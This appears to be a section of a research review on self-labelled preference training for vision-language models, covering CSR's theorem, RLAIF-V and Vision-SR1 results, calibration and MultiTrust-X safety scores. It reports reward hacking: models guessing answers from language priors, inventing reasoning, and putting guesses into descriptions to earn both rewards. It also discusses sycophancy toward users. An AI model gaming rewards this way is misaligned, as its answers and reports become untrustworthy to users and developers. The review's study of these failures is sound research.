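- CLIP has had unlimited training data and recovers the hidden signals as well as a linear method can.
- The true answer depends mostly on the image, while the model relies mostly on the request.

In this system, the model's score for its own answer is the negative squared distance from its average answer. The image score measures how well the answer lines up with the hidden signal in the image. The chosen answer maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, and the rejected answer is an ordinary sample. The model can learn to give the chosen answer every time. By the theorem, some positive weight on the image score then leads to better answers than zero weight.

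$\lambda$ is easy to misread in CSR's theorem. In the reward formula, it is the weight on the image score, so $\lambda = 1$ means that only the image score counts, but in the theorem $\lambda = 1$ means that the image score has no effect. The proof swaps the two weights, although the text before the theorem repeats the original formula.

With $\mu$ for the weight on the image score, the best answer in the proof's version of the system is

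$$y_w = V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t + \frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)}\, U_1 U_1^\top x_v$$

where $U_1 U_1^\top x_v$ is the part of the image that carries the signal. (The paper omits the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the result.) The image score therefore adds back some of the image that the model had neglected.

The last assumption is necessary because putting more weight on the image improves only a model that gives it too little. A version with single numbers instead of vectors shows this. Let the image signal $x_v$ and the request signal $x_t$ be independent, each with a variance of 1, and measure mean squared error after the best possible rescaling of the model's answer. If the true answer is $x_v + 0.1\,x_t$, a model that ignores the image and answers $x_t$ has an error of 1.00. Adding one unit of the image signal to its answer lowers the error to 0.41, and adding ten units lowers it to 0.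 If the true answer is instead $x_v + x_t$ and the model already gives exactly that, adding two more units of the image signal raises the error from 0 to 0.40.

With $\mu = 0$, the chosen answer is the model's own average answer. Self-scoring then removes random variation but doesn't change how much the model neglects the image. The theorem uses this case as its baseline, so the result supports adding an image signal to self-scoring, but it doesn't show that self-scoring improves on the untrained model.

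Real multimodal models meet few of the assumptions that Zhou and colleagues call mild. Answers are sequences of words, CLIP scores can miss a small wrong detail in a long sentence, and requests depend on images, since people seldom ask what time a clock shows when the picture has no clock. The proof also covers only the case of a model that ignores the image completely. The assumption that a model gives too little weight to the image has some support for LLaVA-1.5, which describes objects that are typical of a scene but missing from the image, but this doesn't show that it neglects the image as much as the theorem requires.

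Its main prediction agrees with the ablation of CSR, in which sentence probability and CLIP together did much better than sentence probability alone. The result could have other explanations, because CLIP also adds a text encoder with its own training on captions.

### How the predictions fit the multimodal results

Song and colleagues also had one model verify another's answers. The gap grew when the verifier was stronger and shrank when the model writing the answers was stronger, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect. Both patterns have a counterpart in image description. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on labels from each of three models, and labels from the largest reduced hallucination on Object HalBench the most. Nam and Jeong used the same 72B judge for both models they trained, and improved LLaVA-1.5 far more than they improved the stronger Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

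The prediction that stronger models should remove a larger share of their own errors fits less well. It rests on a result in mathematics, where the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, at least with some ways of asking for a verdict. In Han and colleagues' experiments on Object HalBench, however, the weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, removed a far larger share of its faulty descriptions than Qwen2.5-VL did. The comparison is loose, since the two models differ in more than computation. Skill at checking pictures also may not grow with scale the way skill at checking arithmetic does.

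Results from repeated rounds of training partly match this framework. On grade-school arithmetic, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B. The gains from CSR and OSCAR also shrank after the first round. But the framework allows at least two possible causes for a shrinking gain. The model's verdicts may no longer separate its good answers from its bad ones, or the model may fail to learn from the verdicts during training. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to sample many descriptions from each round's model, select among them with that model's verdicts, and have people compare the quality before and after selection.

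Song and colleagues also found that, over successive rounds, a model became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They suspect that it failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. The usual hallucination tests, such as CHAIR and Object HalBench, normally score one description per request, so they would detect the first effect and miss the second. After several rounds, a multimodal model could have a lower hallucination rate but no longer produce the occasional correct description of a scene it usually gets wrong. Later rounds of self-labelling would need that description as a chosen answer.

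## Reliability beyond image description: reasoning, confidence and safety

Researchers mostly test self-labelled models by counting invented objects in their descriptions or asking them yes-or-no questions about photographs. People also use multimodal models to read signs, solve problems from diagrams and judge how far to trust an answer, and they need the models to refuse some requests. There is less evidence on these uses, and some of it comes from models trained on another model's labels or on an answer key.

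### RLAIF-V's results by type of task

RefoMB, the benchmark from the RLAIF-V paper, covers eight kinds of task, so it gives some idea of where OmniLMM 12B improved after training on its own labels. The table lists the model's win rates against GPT-4V on the test split before and after training.

| Type of task | Instructions | Trustworthiness | Overall, including helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine details, such as objects and colours | 61 | 54.1% → 65.6% | 15.6% → 26.5% |
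| General impression, such as scene and style | 50 | 56.0% → 55.0% | 25.0% → 29.7% |
| Relations between parts of the image | 38 | 35.5% → 56.6% | 25.0% → 39.5% |
| Creative writing | 33 | 43.9% → 54.0% | 6.1% → 18.7% |
| Inferring attributes, such as an object's function | 32 | 48.4% → 55.7% | 17.2% → 25.0% |
| Reading text | 28 | 33.9% → 32.1% | 14.3% → 16.7% |
| Changes over time | 11 | 36.4% → 63.6% | 0.0% → 21.2% |
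| Logic, including code and mathematics | 8 | 6.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 6.3% |

The overall rate rose in every category, so the benefit extended beyond naming objects. But some categories are too small to support a conclusion. The gain in logic was about two instructions out of eight, and the gain on changes over time was three out of eleven.

Reading text is the clearest case in which training didn't help. Including the 11 text instructions from the development split, the trustworthiness rate was 31.8% before training and 32.0% after. Yu and colleagues took some of their training requests from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, so lack of practice is not an obvious explanation. More likely, the model misreads text the same way when it writes an answer and when it checks it. For example, if its image encoder blurs a digit in a shop's closing time, asking the model about that time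 won't make the digit clearer.

### Guessing the answer without the image

Developers often train models to reason about images by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, and reward only the final answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can teach a model to answer without using the image. When asked "What colour is the fire engine?", a model that guesses red from its language prior usually gets the same reward as one that uses the image. It can also write a plausible chain of reasoning based on details that aren't in the picture, since the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

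Wang and colleagues give two main causes. The reward ignores every step before the answer, and the model can reach many answers more easily through its language side than through its visual side. Most of the remedies they list require the model to state what it sees in the image. One method, DoGe, makes the model analyse the image before it receives the question. Another, PEARL, stops the training update on any example where the model fails a perception check.

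Claim checking, as in RLAIF-V, is less prone to this problem because it tests each factual claim in a description, although the labeller can still answer from its prior rather than from the image.

The survey also concludes that external human preference data are still strictly necessary when a model and its evaluator develop together, because purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable internal judge. This conclusion is too strong for the short training runs on images, since OmniLMM 12B improved over four rounds with a labeller that had not gone through RLHF. The conclusion is more plausible for long runs, given the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed in arithmetic.

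### Vision-SR1: answering from a description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, try to discourage guessing by testing whether the model's own description of an image contains enough information to answer the question. Their method uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question:

1. The model receives an image and a question and writes several responses. Each contains a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and a final answer.
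2. A response earns an answer reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer.
3. The model then receives the question and one of its descriptions, without the image, and answers again.
4. The response earns a visual reward of 1 if this second answer also matches the known answer.
5. Both rewards include a small bonus for following the required format.
6. Training makes text with an above-average reward more probable and text with a below-average reward less probable.

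For the last step, each reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage, which measures how far it lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the question is how many chairs stand at a kitchen table, and the known answer is three. Four responses might turn out as follows, leaving out the format bonus:

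| Description mentions | Answer with the image | Answer from the description | Answer advantage | Visual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chairs | Three | Three | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Some chairs | Three | Four | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Four chairs | Four | Four | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Some chairs | Four | Four | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The answer reward alone would score the first two responses equally. The visual reward scores the first one higher because only its description supports the right answer.

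Both rewards depend on an answer key, so these are not strictly self-labels. The model reads its own description, but the known answer determines whether the reading succeeded. "Self-rewarding" here means that no separate model or human annotator has to judge the description, which limits the added training time. In Li and colleagues' example, 20 training steps took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 hours with the answer reward alone.

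The visual reward tests whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, not whether it is true. "Three chairs and a clock on the wall" earns the full reward on the question about chairs even if there is no clock. A model could also guess that there are three chairs and put the guess in its description. If the guess is right, the model earns both rewards without using the image.

The printed loss raises a further doubt. Apart from the penalties for drifting away from the starting model, its form for one response is

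$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[A_{\text{ans}} \log \pi_\theta(\text{first-pass text}) + A_{\text{vis}} \log \pi_\theta(\text{second-pass text})\Big]$$

The description belongs to the first pass, so in this formula the answer advantage changes its probability. The visual advantage applies to the text the model writes when it reasons from the description. If the training code follows the formula, training makes the vague description in the second row more probable and penalises the model only for guessing "four" from it. Training would then improve reasoning from text more directly than it improves the descriptions.

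### How much the visual reward adds

Li and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 questions covering mathematics, science and general images. For comparison, they retrained the same models on the same questions with Vision-R1, an earlier method that uses only the answer reward. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks and accuracy on one of them, HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about visual illusions.

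| Model | Training | Average of seven | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | None | 35.5% | 27.1% |
| | Answer reward only | 47.1% | 67.4% |
| | Vision-SR1 | 48.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 41.5% | 51.7% |
| | Answer reward only | 50.7% | 66.6% |
| | Vision-SR1 | 52.2% | 68.9% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | None | 44.4% | 71.9% |
| | Answer reward only | 46.0% | 74.3% |
| | Vision-SR1 | 49.5% | 75.6% |

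For both Qwen models, the answer reward accounts for most of the improvement, and Vision-SR1 adds less than two points to the average. Some of the gain from the answer reward may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better vision. The untrained 3B model scored 27.1% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Learning the format could explain much of its rise to 67.4%.

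The ablation gives a similar result. When Li and colleagues removed both the visual reward and the separate treatment of the two passes, average accuracy fell from 48.8% to 47.6% for the 3B model and from 52.2% to 50.3% for the 7B model. Because they removed the two together, the experiment doesn't show how much the reward itself contributed. Most of the 7B model's drop comes from VisNumBench, a test of number sense, where accuracy fell from 43.5% to 35.7%. The ablated version differs from the retrained Vision-R1 only in its prompt, yet Vision-R1 scored 43.0% on that test. A different prompt, or chance variation between runs, can evidently change this score about as much as the visual reward appears to.

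A metric called the language shortcut rate measures guessing more directly. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tries to answer each question from the description. The rate is the share of all questions that Gemini gets wrong but the trained model's final answer gets right. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, it was 8.4% for the 3B model with the visual reward and 9.1% without it. For the 7B model it was 8.7% in both cases. These averages are calculated from the individual results, because the printed averages don't match them. On HallusionBench, the visual reward lowered the 7B model's rate from 9.1% to 6.8% but raised the 3B model's from 8.5% to 10.1%.

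These numbers provide little evidence that the visual reward makes models guess less. However, the measure is imperfect because the model still has the image while it reasons. It may notice, for example, a third chair that it left out of its description, and this would count as a shortcut even though the model used the image.

Results on other tests are more favourable to Vision-SR1. On ViLP, which includes images that make the correct answer differ from what the text alone would suggest, the Qwen 7B model scored 45.1% before training, 51.3% with the answer reward and 52.6% with Vision-SR1. On OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, the figures were 27.3%, 31.1% and 44.2%. That is Vision-SR1's largest advantage in these experiments, but for MiMo-VL it was only 2.3 points on the same test.

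Vision-SR1 also did better than the answer reward alone on most of the tests without images. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the Qwen 7B model's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.2% with the answer reward alone, but only to 70.8% with Vision-SR1. On GSM8K, it rose from 86.0% to 87.6% with Vision-SR1 and fell to 85.5% with the answer reward alone. One would expect this pattern if the second pass mainly trains the model to reason from text.

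Some of the training questions are about medical images from the PMC-VQA and VQA-RAD collections. Li and colleagues report no separate score for these images, so their averages shouldn't be read as evidence of reliability in medicine.

### Confidence and admitting uncertainty

A user who can't check an answer needs to know how far to trust it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

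Training a model towards answers it already favours can make its confidence a worse match for its accuracy. Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and is right on 70% of them. If training sharpens the probabilities by squaring them, 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 84% and 16%. The model still favours the same answers, so it is still right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident by 14 points. A test that scores only the most probable answer would show no change.

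Labels from claim checking could raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on how often the labeller rejects or confirms the model's confident errors.

Direct measurements of calibration before and after self-labelled training are hard to find. The six benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used for RLAIF-V score the content of an answer but not the model's confidence in it. The theoretical work on sharpening does not include such measurements for models that describe images.

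Multimodal models are often poorly calibrated to begin with. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) asked models to state their confidence and found a consistent tendency towards miscalibration, although OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. Models trained to reason about images were better calibrated than models trained mainly to follow instructions, a group that includes LLaVA-1.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the models differ in many other ways.

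Work on text models suggests a possible remedy. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) adjusts the reward models used in RLHF to take stated confidence into account. Adjusted versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were shown rejected answers with either a high or a low confidence score attached, and they preferred the low-confidence version, as they should for a bad answer. But someone still has to know which answers are bad. If a self-labeller wrongly accepts the imaginary clock, the same approach would teach the model to be confident about it.

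Models can also learn to leave out what they doubt, as several did when their descriptions became less complete. If a description omits the clock, the user can't tell whether the wall is bare or the model was unsure. RLAIF-V's score doesn't reward the model for explaining which, because "I can't tell whether there is a clock" makes no checkable claim about the kitchen and so scores no better than not mentioning the clock. The shift towards "no" in Han and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 is worse in this respect, because the model denied true relations instead of expressing doubt.

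### Harmful requests, privacy and misleading input

Broadly defined, trustworthiness also includes refusing harmful requests, protecting personal information and treating people fairly. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiTrust-X, a suite of 32 tasks that tests these qualities together. Across 30 models, scores on most of its ten sub-aspects were only weakly correlated, so a good score on one is a poor predictor of scores on the others.

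MultiTrust-X also tested eight methods for making LLaVA-1.5 7B more trustworthy. One was the 7B version of RLAIF-V, which doesn't use self-labels. MultiTrust-X has no result for a model that labelled its own answers. The table compares RLAIF-V 7B with SPA-VL, which trains on preference pairs about safety. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| What the tasks test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | RLAIF-V 7B | SPA-VL |
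|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and inference | 54.1 | 50.4 | 48.1 |
| Resistance to misleading input | 48.4 | 38.4 | 40.3 |
| Unusual kinds of image | 74.1 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
| Deliberately altered input | 28.5 | 37.3 | 29.6 |
| Avoiding toxic output | 58.0 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 37.4 | 56.4 | 91.8 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 70.6 | 70.6 | 83.1 |
| Avoiding biased preferences | 38.5 | 51.8 | 72.4 |
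| Recognising private information | 48.3 | 50.9 | 53.8 |
| Not leaking private information | 26.8 | 64.8 | 99.3 |
| Average | 48.5 | 55.4 | 66.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods against hallucination don't significantly improve resistance to harmful content, but their results support this less for RLAIF-V than for visual contrastive decoding, the other such method they tested. RLAIF-V added 19 points to the score on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Visual contrastive decoding lowered the same score by 9 points.

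The largest gain, 38 points, is in avoiding leaks of private information, and it accounts for more than half of the rise in the average. The tasks include identifying details about celebrities from photographs and repeating personal data from earlier in a conversation. A model that has learned not to state details it can't see might also reveal less private information, but the results don't test this guess.

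SPA-VL did much better on jailbreaks, fairness and leaks, which shows that preference training can change these behaviours when the preference pairs are about them. RLAIF-V's labels reward factual accuracy about images, so a large improvement in safety would be a side effect. A developer who wanted safety from self-labels would have to ask the labeller about harm as well as truth, and check whether a small model can judge harm reliably.

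RLAIF-V's scores on truthfulness tasks are surprisingly poor. Its accuracy on basic perception rose from 66.9% to 74.6%, but its overall score on perception and inference tasks fell, so it must have done worse on other tasks in that group. Its resistance to misleading input fell by ten points. However, all eight methods scored between 8 and 13 points below the untrained model on misleading input, including two that change only the image encoder and three that change only how the model generates answers. Such different methods are unlikely to share such a large side effect, and a difference in how the untrained model was tested could also explain the pattern.

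The tasks with misleading input come closest to a test of sycophancy, because some include a false statement in the question. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes sycophancy as putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, and links it to human feedback that favours answers people like to hear. Replacing human raters with self-labels may not remove sycophancy, since the labeller may have acquired it in earlier training. The checking questions in RLAIF-V are also neutrally worded, so a labeller that correctly answers "no" to "Is there a clock on the wall?" might still give way to a user who writes "I can see a clock on the wall. What time does it show?" Testing OmniLMM 12B on both forms, before and after training on its own labels, would show whether the improvement holds when the user is wrong.
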